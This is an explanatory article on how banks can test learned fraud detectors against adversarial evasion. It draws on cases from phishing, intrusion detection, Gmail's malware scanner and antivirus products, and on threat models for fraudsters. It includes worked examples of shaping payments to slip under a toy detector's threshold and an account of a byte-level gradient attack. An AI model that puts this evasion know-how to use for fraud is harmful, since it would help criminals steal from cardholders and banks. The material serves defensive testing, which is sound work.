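# Testing fraud detectors against adversarial examples: how crafted transactions evade learned models

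## How a fraud detector works and what it means to evade one

A fraud detector is software that scores payments by how likely they are to be fraudulent, so that a bank or payment firm can refuse some and send others to human investigators. Large detectors usually combine hand-written rules with a model trained on past payments whose outcomes are known. People who work out how such a model behaves can sometimes shape a fraud so that the model scores it as legitimate. Researchers call this an evasion attack, in which someone changes an input at decision time so that a trained model misclassifies it. They call the crafted input an adversarial example.

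Global losses from card fraud reached $33.41 billion in 2024, according to *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on fraud models. That total covers all card fraud, and it is much less clear how much of it involved deliberate evasion of a model. A bank that wants to know how well its own detector resists evasion has to attack it under controlled conditions. To do that well, it needs to understand the parts of the system that a payment passes through.

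### One payment, from request to retraining

Suppose someone with stolen card details tries to spend €1,000 at a web shop. The cardholder has never bought there, has paid €200 on average over the past 30 days, and made one other payment earlier the same day. The fraudster submits a raw transaction, which consists of the amount, time, payee, device and a few similar fields.

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) describes five layers of control, based on a system that their industrial partner runs every day. In the first, the terminal queries a server at the card issuer, which checks within milliseconds whether the card is active, whether the balance and spending limit cover the amount, and how many attempts the payer has made. The second layer consists of blocking rules, which are if-then statements that investigators write by hand. The real rules are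 confidential, but a realistic one would deny any internet transaction on an unsecured website. Blocking rules use only the data in the request, not the card's history, and must be precise enough to stop very few honest customers. The €1,000 payment breaks none of them, so the system authorises it.

The system then adds the card's history by computing aggregated features, which are model inputs that summarise several transactions, such as the number of payments in a day or the average spend per week. It combines these with the raw fields into one list of numbers, a point in what researchers call feature space. A €1,000 payment is unremarkable by itself but worth checking if it is five times the cardholder's average. *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*, a chapter of the Fraud Detection Handbook, an open textbook from the Université Libre de Bruxelles, calls it nearly impossible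 to tell frauds from genuine payments using raw information alone.

Two layers then score the enriched payment. One is another set of hand-written rules, called scoring rules, which might assign a fraud score of 0.95 when the previous purchase took place on another continent less than an hour earlier. The other is a learned model that outputs a probability of fraud, which can depend on combinations of features that no investigator has thought of. Payments with high scores become alerts. Investigators contact the cardholder, record the payment as genuine or fraudulent, block the card if it was fraud, and review the card's other recent payments. They have time for only a few alerts a day. The number or share of transactions they can review is called the alert budget, and it limits how far down the list of payments, ranked by score, they can go.

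Not all firms arrange the layers in this order. In the system that *ARMS* (2020) describes, the model comes first. Rules then take its score and the features and return "accept", "alert" or "decline", with priorities to settle conflicts between rules. The order matters to a tester because it affects what a fraudster gains by evading the model. Where the score can lead to a decline, the fraudster gets the money. In the arrangement that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the €1,000 has already gone through, and the fraudster gains more time before anyone blocks the card. A typical system has both kinds of stage, according to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022). Its real-time stage uses simple rules and models that work on raw fields, and it lets doubtful payments pass because blocking an honest one annoys the customer. A large share of frauds therefore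 reaches the later stage.

The last step is slow because, although investigators return their verdicts within the working day, cardholders dispute a payment only when they read their statement, and the paperwork adds further delay. If a payment has been neither investigated nor disputed after perhaps a month, the firm labels it genuine and adds it to the training data. A fraud that both the detector and the cardholder missed therefore becomes a training example of honest behaviour.

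Firms retrain because spending habits and fraud tactics change over time, which is called concept drift. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues retrain two classifiers every day and average their outputs. One learns from investigators' recent verdicts, and the other learns from older, more complete labels. They keep the two separate because investigators check only cards that the previous model ranked as suspicious, so the verdicts are a skewed sample of the day's transactions. Evasion makes this bias worse, because a successful evasion raises no alert and enters the recent labels only if another payment on the same card raises one.

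One remedy is to have investigators also check a random sample of payments. *FAA Framework* (2025), a proposal for automating fraud investigations, treats such sampling as crucial for finding patterns that existing models miss. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues were sceptical because investigators who already have more alerts than they can check would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine. They also objected that each such check leaves a riskier payment unexamined. The sample still seems worthwhile for a bank that worries about evasion, since it is almost the only source of recent labels that an attacker cannot avoid.

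### A toy detector

An invented detector with four inputs makes the scoring step concrete:

z = −6 + 0.002A + 0.5(A/M) + 0.8c + 1.5n

Here A is the amount in euros, M is the account's 30-day mean payment, c is the number of payments in 24 hours including this one, and n is 1 for a new payee and 0 otherwise. The detector raises an alert when z is 0 or more. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns z into a probability of fraud, so the alert threshold is a probability of 0.5.

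For the payment at the web shop, A = 1,000, M = 200, c = 2 and n = 1. The amount adds 2.0, its ratio to the usual payment adds 2.5, the two payments in a day add 1.6 and the new payee adds 1.5. The total is 7.6, and subtracting 6 gives z = 1.6, a probability of about 0.83, so the detector flags the payment. If the same cardholder spends €50 at a familiar shop and makes no other payment that day, z is about −5 and the probability is below 0.01.

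This toy detector is too simple to deploy. IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online card payments, has 392 raw columns, which Zeng and colleagues turn into 537 model inputs. But like real detectors, the toy relies partly on the account's history, which will matter throughout. Only A comes straight from the payment form, while M, c and n all depend on what the account did before.

### Rare frauds, and how to score a detector

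The public dataset *creditcard*, which Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) released, contains 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013. Of these, 492 (0.17%) are frauds. The share was about 0.2% in the much larger private data behind the five-layer description. Other public datasets have more fraud, with 0.6% in the simulated Sparkov dataset and 3.5% in IEEE-CIS.

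At these fraud rates, accuracy is close to useless. A program that labels every payment legitimate is right 99.83% of the time on *creditcard* and catches no fraud. Accuracy also barely changes under attack. If all 492 frauds evaded an otherwise perfect detector, its accuracy would fall only from 100% to 99.83%.

The area under the ROC curve, a popular alternative, is better but still makes detectors look more effective than they are. The curve plots the share of frauds caught against the share of genuine payments wrongly flagged, and wrongly flagging 1% of genuine payments looks negligible on it. On *creditcard*, that 1% is about 2,800 false alarms, so even a detector that caught every fraud would be wrong in about six out of seven alerts.

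Fraud researchers therefore prefer measures that include precision, the share of alerts that are frauds. They pair it with recall, the share of frauds that raise an alert. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves, is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly the fraud share, here 0.0017, for a random one. Zeng and colleagues use it as their main measure, but it becomes very noisy when frauds are few. Before any attack, their small neural network scored 0.683 ± 0.189 on *creditcard* across three random seeds. They tested on a fifth of a 10% subsample, which contains about ten frauds.

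PR-AUC also takes in thresholds that no team could staff, so it helps to report precision or recall within the alert budget as well. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* works through a simulated day with 55 frauds on which investigators can check 100 payments. A very simple decision tree puts 26 of the frauds among its top 100. Precision is 26%, where even a perfect ranking could have reached only 55%, and recall within the budget is 47%. Real volumes are harsher. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data* has around 400,000 transactions and some 300 defrauded cards a day, so a team that could check 100 cards would find a third of them at best. (Counting cards rather than payments makes sense here, because one phone call settles every recent payment on a card.)

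The budget also changes the attacker's task. If investigators review the 100 most suspicious payments each day, a fraudulent payment escapes review by scoring lower than the hundredth payment on the list, even if its score is still high. In practice, detectors raise alerts as payments arrive instead of ranking them at the end of the day, so they have to approximate the budget with a score threshold like the toy detector's.

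### Why the model is often a set of trees

A decision tree runs a payment through a series of threshold tests, such as whether the amount is above 500 or the payee is new, until it reaches a leaf that carries a score. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier trees combined. Zeng and colleagues include XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, because boosted trees remain a common production choice for fraud detection and deep neural networks do not consistently beat them on tabular data. The Fraud Detection Handbook also lists boosting among the state-of-the-art methods, along with random forests, which average many separately grown trees.

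The likely reasons for using decision trees are practical. Payment data mix euros, counts and yes-or-no flags, and the trees' threshold tests handle all of them without rescaling. Trees also pick up combinations, such as a large payment to a new payee, and they are fast enough for systems that may have only tens of milliseconds per payment.

Tree models are awkward to test because their scores change in steps. Changing an input has no effect until its value crosses one of the model's thresholds, and then the score jumps. Many attack methods from image research follow the slope of a smooth model, but a tree model has no slope to follow. The toy detector is a smooth logistic regression instead, because its arithmetic fits on one line.

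### What counts as evasion

Detectors miss many frauds that nobody has disguised. On the Handbook's simulated day, 29 of the 55 frauds fell outside the top 100. Evasion concerns only the frauds that the detector would catch if the fraudster submitted them unchanged.

Let x be the raw transaction that the fraudster wants to make, h the account's history, φ the computation that turns the two into features, s the model's score and τ the alert threshold. The attacker looks for a changed transaction x′ that solves this problem:

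minimise C(x, x′) over all x′ in F(x, h), subject to s(φ(x′, h)) < τ

F is the set of feasible changes, meaning those after which the record still follows every rule for a real transaction. C measures what the fraudster loses by making the change, such as money or time. Evasion means finding the feasible change with the lowest C that makes the model classify the record as legitimate. In the toy detector, s is z and τ is 0, so the attacker must lower z by a little more than 1.6 points.

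Most of the general literature defines C differently. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes the common formulation, in which C is a mathematical distance and the attacker keeps x′ as close to x as possible. This is reasonable for images, since a person who looks at the altered picture should notice nothing. But a fraudster has far more reason to care about money than about distance. Zeng and colleagues still use a distance, limiting the change in any processed input to 0.1, but they say this is a first stress test and doesn't model what an attack costs.

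Whether an attack is feasible matters as much as its cost. A program that edits the feature list directly could set M, last month's average, to 1,000 and lower z to −0.4, but a fraudster can't enter that average on a payment form. Zeng and colleagues report how many altered records both change the prediction and remain valid, because a bank can reject an impossible record before the model scores it. One of their examples of an impossible record is a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

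Poisoning is a different attack, in which someone adds or alters training data so that the model learns the wrong patterns. Model extraction means copying a model by sending it inputs and learning from its outputs, often to prepare for evasion.

### From spam filters to bank payments

Evasion predates the current interest in neural networks. In 2002 David Wagner and Paolo Soto described mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors, in which attackers make their activity resemble normal behaviour. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004 John Graham-Cumming showed that one learning spam filter could be used to find words that, when added to a message, would get it past another. In the same year Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues noted that spammers could get past linear filters by inserting "good" words. A linear filter adds up a weight for each word, so enough innocent words outweigh the suspicious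 ones. The toy detector adds up its four terms the same way.

Around 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that support vector machines and neural networks could also be evaded, although many researchers had hoped that non-linear models would resist such attacks. Their method follows the model's gradient, the direction in which its score changes fastest. At about the same time, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that slight changes to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. The image results drew most of the attention, and many of the standard attack methods come from that line of work.

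Research on adversarial attacks came late to banking. In 2020, Michele Carminati and colleagues attacked banking fraud detectors with an attacker who could freely choose the time and amount of a payment but could not directly change the aggregated features. In 2021, Francesco Cartella and colleagues adapted existing attacks to tabular, imbalanced data. They tested them on a German loans dataset, which, as Lunghi and colleagues point out, is much smaller and less imbalanced than most bank data. Lunghi and colleagues found few other studies of attacks on fraud detection, and little in any of them about the conditions a real fraudster would face: a limited supply of stolen cards, verdicts that arrive after the payment has gone through, and a model that changes while the attacker is studying it. Each of these should make evasion harder than it looks in an experiment on a fixed dataset, but nobody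 had measured by how much.

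## Judging how serious the threat is: evidence from deployed security systems

How much effort a bank should put into testing for evasion depends on who is likely to try it and how. Much of the evidence from working systems comes not from fraud detection but from spam filters, phishing detectors, antivirus products and network intrusion detectors. Some attacks have worked only in tests on models the researchers set up themselves, while others have worked on live systems. In a few cases, criminals have tried to evade a detector for gain, and only these cases show that somebody thought evasion worth the effort.

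### The argument that real attackers guess

Many published attacks compute the model's gradient. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that criminals have little reason to do so. Several of its authors worked in industry, including at Meta and the Norton Research Group, and could describe systems that outsiders rarely see. They also reviewed the 88 papers on attacking or defending learned models that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only neural networks, 63% used images, and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only a fifth included experiments on real systems. Little of that literature applies directly to testing boosted trees on payment data.

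Apruzzese and colleagues argue mainly from cost. They say that anyone with enough resources can beat any defence, so a defence works by making an attack cost more than it earns, and a sensible attacker picks the cheapest method that works. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who said that the expensive part is engineering a tool that can produce varied attacks with no obvious marks in common, not the optimisation behind an adversarial example. Berlin also asked why a firm should prioritise this threat when so many attacks of more common kinds already get past its detection.

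The toy detector gives an idea of what the mathematics is worth. A fraudster who knows nothing about the detector might simply halve the €1,000 payment, which lowers z to −0.65 and gets it through. A fraudster who knew every weight could calculate that any amount up to about €644 passes. On this payment, complete knowledge of the model earns an extra €144, which would hardly cover the effort of acquiring it. (A real detector with hundreds of inputs is harder to guess at, so the gap would probably be wider.)

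Crafting transactions to evade a model is more worthwhile if the fraudster can reuse the same knowledge on thousands of stolen cards. Schneier (2023), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, pointed out that attacking a model through its ordinary inputs is much safer for the attacker than breaking into the network it runs on. He also thought that such attacks could scale better than hacking computers one at a time. Whether fraudsters find it worthwhile to compute these transactions therefore probably depends on how long a weakness lasts and how many payments they can make before the bank reacts.

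Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that attackers face a whole system, of which the model is one part, and can see very little of it. Their example is Facebook's spam defence, which has four layers. The first looks for automation, such as scripts and bots, and so cuts off anyone who sends many trial messages in a short time. The second checks whether the sender obtained access to the account legitimately. The third examines behaviour, such as how fast the account acts and how it interacts with other users. Only the fourth classifies the content, and this is where Facebook uses the deep networks that academic attacks usually target.

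A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, show a puzzle meant to stop bots, or wait before acting, and its response to the same post can vary. This evidence is a description of the system, not an experiment, and includes no figures for how many spammers get through. But it shows why an attack that assumes unlimited queries (submissions to the target that reveal something about its decision) and clear answers may not work against such a system.

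Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), a team from Microsoft and the University of Washington, reached a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, after examining deployed systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. They considered unsophisticated attacks more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. They often traced weaknesses to the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. They also found that attackers seldom succeed at the first attempt, even when they know every software component and model parameter. This matters for payments because a fraudster can lose the use of a stolen card after a failed attempt.

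Firms have shown little concern. Three of the 28 organisations in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), an interview study of industry, said they secured their machine-learning systems. When Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about countermeasures in 2022, the general response was "Why do so?" But these surveys measure defenders' concern, and a firm that never looks for adversarial examples is unlikely to find any.

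Incident records have a similar weakness, because an evasion is reported only if somebody notices it and the victim is willing to publish. In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These counts are weak evidence of how often evasion happens.

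### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

The best evidence of criminals evading detectors for gain comes from phishing, in which they imitate a company's web page to collect passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the logs of a commercial phishing detector from a security company. The detector combines several image classifiers that examine logos, overall appearance and input forms. It scores each page, blocks or allows it accordingly, and sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

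The team focused on the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two researchers reviewed about half of these, 4,600 screenshots, until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The others were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

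The tricks in the 100 pages were simple, and some pages used more than one. The phishers had altered the style of the company's name in 25 pages, blurred the logo in 23, and cropped the logo or other parts of the page in 20. Another 16 pages left out the company's name. A few disguised the words around the login form, with spellings such as "Passwrd". Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades.

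Criminals made these pages and the detector was in commercial use, so the study is good evidence that people try to evade learned models for money. It is weaker evidence for the claim in its title, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, because nobody can tell from a finished page how its maker produced it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this. In their conference slides for the paper, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

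The study's sample is also a problem, because it included only pages that the detector couldn't classify confidently. If a phisher had used gradients and fully succeeded, the detector would have scored the page as safe with high confidence, and the analysts would never have seen it. The study therefore can't show how common such attacks are, although it shows that simple tricks are common enough to find by hand.

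Yuan, Hao and colleagues, in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, have since described phishing detectors in operation as prone to evasion, citing both academic attacks and analyses of pages that criminals put online. But a phishing page must also persuade a person to type in a password, and a blurred or missing logo may put people off, so Yuan and colleagues studied how users perceive such pages, as did Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*. A payment with stolen card details usually doesn't have to persuade a person, so the fraudster can change it in ways that would look odd to one, as long as the detector passes it and no investigator reads it.

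A 2021 contest gives some idea of how much work evasion takes. Contestants, most of them security enthusiasts, received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code so that the pages looked the same but evaded seven detectors. They could submit any page and receive a phishing probability, which is far more than a bank tells a payer. An evasion counted when the probability fell below 0.1. Four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

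The winners, two scientists from the security firm Kaspersky, needed an average of only 32 queries per page and submitted their last pages on day 42, the final day. They had first planned to copy the detectors by sending large numbers of queries, but dropped this plan when they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred. Instead, they relied on their knowledge of web pages and waited to see what the other teams did. The third-placed contestant, working alone, had finished by day 12 with 608 queries. The team with nearly 10,000 queries had probably automated the work, so its attack may have taken the least human effort of the four.

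For a bank, a limit on queries therefore stops some attackers much more effectively than others. It would have stopped the automated team early but done little against people who knew how phishing detectors work and made a few good guesses. The equivalent for payments is a fraudster with long experience of what banks decline.

### Intrusion detectors that give outsiders no answer

A network intrusion detector watches the traffic on an organisation's network and alerts its administrators to suspicious connections. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, first posted in 2023 and revised in March 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) worked through everything an attacker would have to achieve to evade such a detector. An outsider can't edit the model's numerical inputs, and doesn't learn what the model decided because the alerts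 go to the administrators. The attacker can alter network packets, but one alteration shifts several inputs at once and may break the connection or make the attack harmless. Some inputs also depend on how the victim's computer replies, which the attacker doesn't control.

elShehaby and Matrawy singled out three published attacks as the most practical, and found a catch in each:

- Giovanni Apruzzese, the first author of the paper on real attackers, and two others padded packets with between 1 and 100 random bytes. This needs no knowledge of the model, but it can make the traffic easier to detect.
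- Ennaji and colleagues inferred the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times and processor load. These signs also vary with ordinary traffic, and collecting them takes long enough that administrators may notice.
- Debicha and colleagues trained a substitute model, one that imitates the target, and built their attacks on that. They assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data.

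The same paper also tests whether frequent retraining protects a detector. The experiment used a purpose-built detector, trained on a public dataset of network traffic from 2018, with three types of model: a simple neural network, a convolutional network and a support vector machine. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and could edit its inputs directly, both of which the paper considers unrealistic. When the attacker used current gradients, all three models performed much worse. When the gradients were one day old and the detector had retrained in the meantime, accuracy returned to above 90% and stayed there the following day. The new training data contained no adversarial examples, so ordinary retraining was enough.

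Some banks also retrain every day, but this result offers them only limited encouragement. The experiment covered three days, on a detector that no organisation was using, and the attacker made no attempt to allow for retraining. An attacker who expects the model to change could train several substitute models and look for alterations that fool them all. When Google researchers tried this against a different kind of model, retraining helped much less.

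In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy returned to the question in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, where they call gradient attacks "not particularly practical" against real intrusion detectors. Their experiments, about 2,200 in all, instead tested how a neural network's design affects its robustness when the attacker knows everything about it. For the claim about practicality, they cite their own earlier paper and Apruzzese and colleagues, so the three papers are closer to one line of argument than to three independent findings.

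The argument about access is persuasive for intrusion detectors, and it doesn't depend on the retraining experiment. It is weaker when the attacker can obtain the model or gets a response from the system.

### Gmail's malware scanner

The strongest counterexample comes from Google. To scan attachments for malware, Gmail first runs a fast check for known malicious files, then identifies the file type and sends the attachment to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. Part of that routing relies on Magika, a neural network that Google has also released to the public. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked the router rather than the specialised scanners. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another file type, the file goes to a scanner that doesn't check for malicious PDFs.

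The public and production versions of Magika had identical parameters, so the researchers could mount a white-box attack (one with full knowledge of the model) without inside information about the parameters. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. The attack used gradients to find the bytes that most influenced the result and changed them one at a time.

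Changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time in a test on 1,130 files of 113 types. That test did not check whether the altered files still worked. The researchers then took seven common formats, including PDF, Word and Excel files, and changed only parts that a program ignores or treats as comments. Changing 13 bytes was then enough to fool Magika 90% of the time, and with more changes the attack always succeeded.

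These percentages measure how often Magika assigned the wrong file type, which is easier to achieve than getting malware through Gmail. The researchers report only one demonstration against the whole system. They took a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't recognise, altered it to fool Magika and older file-type checks, and emailed it to a second account of their own, where Gmail delivered it. They also had to remove ".pdf" from the file's name, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending to the PDF scanner, whatever type Magika assigned. A recipient might be less willing to open a file without an extension, and some computers wouldn't be able to open it, although it opened correctly on a version of Linux.

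The researchers had Gmail's permission and sent nothing to other users. Their study shows that a gradient attack can work on a live system with a very large number of users, but it doesn't show that any criminal has done the same. A gradient attack can also be the easier option, because changing a few bytes to avoid a specialised scanner takes less work than disguising the malware from it.

To defend the production model, the researchers scramble each file's bytes before the model reads them. They use one round of AES, a standard encryption method, with a key that only Google knows. Full encryption would hide the patterns the model needs, but a single round leaves enough of them for it to learn. This takes less than a microsecond per file. The researchers then simulated a well-resourced attacker who trains 512 substitute models with different keys and looks for changes that fool them all.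 That attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

The scrambling accounts for only part of the drop in attack success from 90% with 13 changed bytes to 20% with 50, because the first figure is for an attacker who has the model and the second is for one who has to imitate it. The researchers tested the simplest alternative, retraining the model from a new random starting point and keeping the result private. Attacks built on one substitute model then succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, so secrecy by itself explains some of the improvement. But as the attacker trained more substitutes, the success rate climbed back towards that of a direct attack. The scrambling held up much better against this strategy. It doesn't protect against someone who obtains the key, and an attacker who can query the production model directly also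 does better than one who relies on substitutes.

This result limits what one can conclude from the retraining experiment on intrusion detectors. Retraining spoils an attack prepared for one exact version of a model. It may offer little protection against an attack built to fool many versions if the attacker can get similar training data. That was fairly easy for Magika, because the researchers could collect 20 million files from public sources. A fraudster would find it much harder to collect labelled bank payments.

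### Malware against commercial antivirus products

Windows malware detection is a closer parallel to fraud detection in one respect, because some of the detectors are sets of decision trees. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, attacked a tree-based detector that works on features computed from each program. A tree model has no gradient, so they used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the more successful of many random variations and varies those again. The algorithm added new sections to the malware file and filled them with pieces of harmless programs, which did not change what the malware did. The attack needed 10 to 500 queries, compared with tens of thousands for earlier methods, and added about 700 kilobytes to a file on average.

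They then checked whether the attack would transfer, that is, succeed against models other than the one it was built on. They altered a sample of Petya, a well-known piece of ransomware, until it evaded the tree model, then uploaded it to VirusTotal, which scans files with many commercial antivirus products. Of these products, 59 had detected the original but only 40 detected the altered version, even though the attack had not been designed for any of them.

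Researchers did this too, with real products, but the evidence has gaps. It concerns a single file, although the authors cite earlier work in which the same attack succeeded with many other programs. The article also does not compare the file with a version of Petya that had the same amount of unoptimised material added. Some of the 19 products may have relied on recognising the exact file, in which case almost any change would have fooled them. VirusTotal scanned the file without a victim running it, whereas antivirus software on a computer may also react to what a program does once it starts.

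Someone testing fraud models can give more weight to the query count than to the number of products, because an attacker can evade a tree-based detector without gradients and with only a few hundred queries. However, the attacker had unusual freedom, since a lot can be added to a program without changing what it does. Adding activity to a bank account takes money or time and may itself look suspicious.

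### What carries over to payment fraud

None of these cases involves payments, so a bank has to ask which of their conditions also apply to fraudsters. The clearest difference from intrusion detection is that a fraudster learns almost at once whether a payment has gone through, while someone attacking a network gets no feedback from the detector. But the result is hard to interpret, because a decline may come from the card's status, the balance, a blocking rule or the model. The fraudster is in much the same position as the spammer who can't tell which of Facebook's layers was responsible. Where the model scores payments only after authorisation, an approval reveals nothing about the score, so the fraudster has to infer it from how long the card keeps working.

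Fraudsters have much less control over a model's inputs than malware attackers do. In most common file formats, a malware attacker can freely change more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes. A fraudster chooses the amount, the time, the payee and a few other fields, while many of the model's inputs depend on the card's history. In experiments on bank data, researchers have evaded fraud models under similar restrictions, but these experiments show only what is possible in a test.

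The phishing evidence carries over to fraud best on motive. Phishers and fraudsters both want money, and both can try something simple and see whether it works. Fraudsters are probably at least as willing as phishers to make easy changes, such as a smaller amount or a different time of day. This is an inference from one kind of crime to another, but a bank can check it against its own records.

The bank could repeat the phishing study with confirmed frauds that scored just below the alert threshold. For each one, analysts would look for earlier declined attempts from the same device or to the same payee. A series of attempts in which one detail changes until a payment passes would suggest that someone was probing the system. Because cardholders dispute many of the frauds that the detector missed, analysts could also include frauds that the model confidently scored as legitimate, which the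 phishing study couldn't cover. They would still miss frauds that no cardholder noticed, and probing spread across unconnected cards and devices.

The skill an attack requires also affects how many people might attempt it. Demetrio and colleagues built their attacks with a published software library, which includes a command-line program that lets people create adversarial malware without writing code. Nasr and colleagues withheld their attack code so that criminals couldn't use it in malware campaigns. Attacking a particular bank would take more than a general library, because someone would have to work out which payments are possible and what each trial costs.

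AI coding agents, which write and run programs on request, could plausibly reduce that work. If Berlin is right that tools are the expensive part of an attack, agents would lower the largest cost. They would help less with obtaining stolen cards or shortening the delay before a fraudster learns the result. None of the experiments above measured how much skill or time an agent saves. Researchers could measure this by giving people of similar ability the same test detector and query limit, letting half of them use an agent, and comparing how long each group took to achieve its first valid evasion. Until a bank has figures like that, it would be unwise to assume it can safely ignore an attack because the attack needs an expert programmer.

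For most banks, the evidence justifies testing simple changes first. Criminals already use such changes against phishing detectors, and a tester can easily try them on past frauds. Tests that give the attacker limited feedback come next, because a fraudster can learn even from an approval or decline.

White-box tests are still worth running, even if no fraudster computes a gradient. The bank already has its model, so it can find the worst case far more easily than an outsider could. Apruzzese and colleagues' argument changes how to read the result. A white-box attack that evades the detector 90% of the time shows how much the bank depends on secrecy and its other controls, but doesn't mean that 90% of frauds will get through. These tests are more urgent if the bank uses a public model, as Gmail did, or buys one that the vendor also supplies to other banks, since a single leak could then expose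 all of them.

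## Stating what the attacker wants, knows and controls

An evasion rate means little unless the tester specifies what the simulated attacker wanted, knew and could change. Testers set this out in advance in a threat model, usually under the headings of goal, knowledge and capabilities. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) organise their guide to attacks on card fraud detection around threat models.

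A wrong threat model costs a bank money whether it underestimates or overestimates attackers. Lunghi and colleagues warned in 2023 that a bank may deploy few defences or none if it underestimates them. If it overestimates them, it adds robustness it doesn't need, which causes more false alarms and makes it miss more ordinary frauds.

### What the attacker wants

Carminati, Santini and colleagues describe evasion as an attack on the integrity of the bank's decisions in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*. The fraudster wants the detector to accept a fraud, not to shut it down or extract customers' data. Fooling the model once may not earn the fraudster much, so Carminati and colleagues gave their simulated attackers a plan for each victim, ranging from 20 payments of €2,500 to five of €15,000, and reported the money stolen as well as the evasion rate.

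The toy detector shows how the two can differ. It flags the €1,000 payment, and the most a fraudster could get past it in one payment is about €644. The fraudster can then pay other new payees on the same day. Each payment raises c by 1, so with M held at €200, the limits for the next three payments are about €467, €289 and €111. A fifth payment would raise an alert at any amount. The four payments total about €1,510, which is more than the original €1,000.

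More generally, the attacker tries to maximise

E[A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T] − K

Here A₁, A₂ and so on are the amounts, and T is the number of payments that go through before the bank blocks the card or account. K covers the cost of obtaining the card and the risk of prosecution, and E is an average over everything the attacker can't predict. T depends on the payments themselves, since a large one may prompt the bank to block the card or account.

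The evasion rate for single payments gives little information about T. In one of Carminati and colleagues' experiments, the least informed attacker got 63% of payments past a random forest. When the researchers counted all the payments from one account as a single attack, the same detector caught 93% of attacks. If the bank blocks an account at the first alert, the 93% figure is a better indicator of its losses.

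### What the attacker knows

Carminati and colleagues describe an attacker's knowledge with five items:

Θ = (D, X, f, w, H)

D is the data the bank used to train its model, and X is the set of features, including how the bank computes them. The learning algorithm is f, and w stands for the trained parameters and settings. H, the victim's past transactions, was added to an older scheme because nobody can calculate an aggregated feature without the payments it summarizes.

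They mark an item with a hat if the attacker knows nothing about it and with a tilde if the attacker knows part of it. Their black-box attacker, for instance, is (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ, H̃). They define four types:

| Attacker | D | X | f | w | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | full | full | full | full | full |
| Gray-box | none | full | none | none | one month |
| Black-box with data | full | none | none | none | full |
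| Black-box | none | none | none | none | one month |

The weaker attackers know more than their labels imply. Even the black-box attacker has a month of the victim's payments, an average of 18 for customers who make more than five a month, and a separate set of bank transactions for training a substitute model. In the experiments, that set came from the same bank, about two years earlier. Carminati and colleagues consider such a dataset the hardest thing for a real attacker to get, because banks rarely release their data. In their results, partial knowledge of the system added little to the attacker's success, while full knowledge increased it substantially.

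The tuple has no entry for hand-written rules, the alert threshold or the alert budget. A tester should add all three, since a fraudster who knows the model but not the rules may still fail.

An attacker could obtain the five items in different ways. An insider could copy any of them. An old dataset may leak, or another bank's dataset may be similar enough to use instead. Someone who has taken over a customer's account can read H from the transaction list. The features in X are already partly public. Carminati and colleagues, for example, chose time windows of an hour, a day, a week and a month because those were the most common in published research. If a bank tells a customer that it declined a payment for being unusually large, it confirms a feature based on payment size. Approvals and declines reveal a little about f and w, although the rules also affect those decisions.

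Some leaked information also goes out of date faster than others. A copy of w is much less useful to the attacker after the bank retrains the model, while the list of features may stay the same for years.

Researchers disagree about how much leaked information to assume the attacker has. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) gives the attacker the training set, on the grounds that each layer of a system should be secure even if the others fail. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) accepts that a skilful attacker could in principle obtain any secret, but doubts that anyone could do so on a large enough scale to threaten the whole system. Its attacker knows how such detectors work in general, but not the current parameters or the card's history. The first assumption suits a test of the model by itself, while the second is better for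 estimating what ordinary card thieves could do.

### How much access outsiders have

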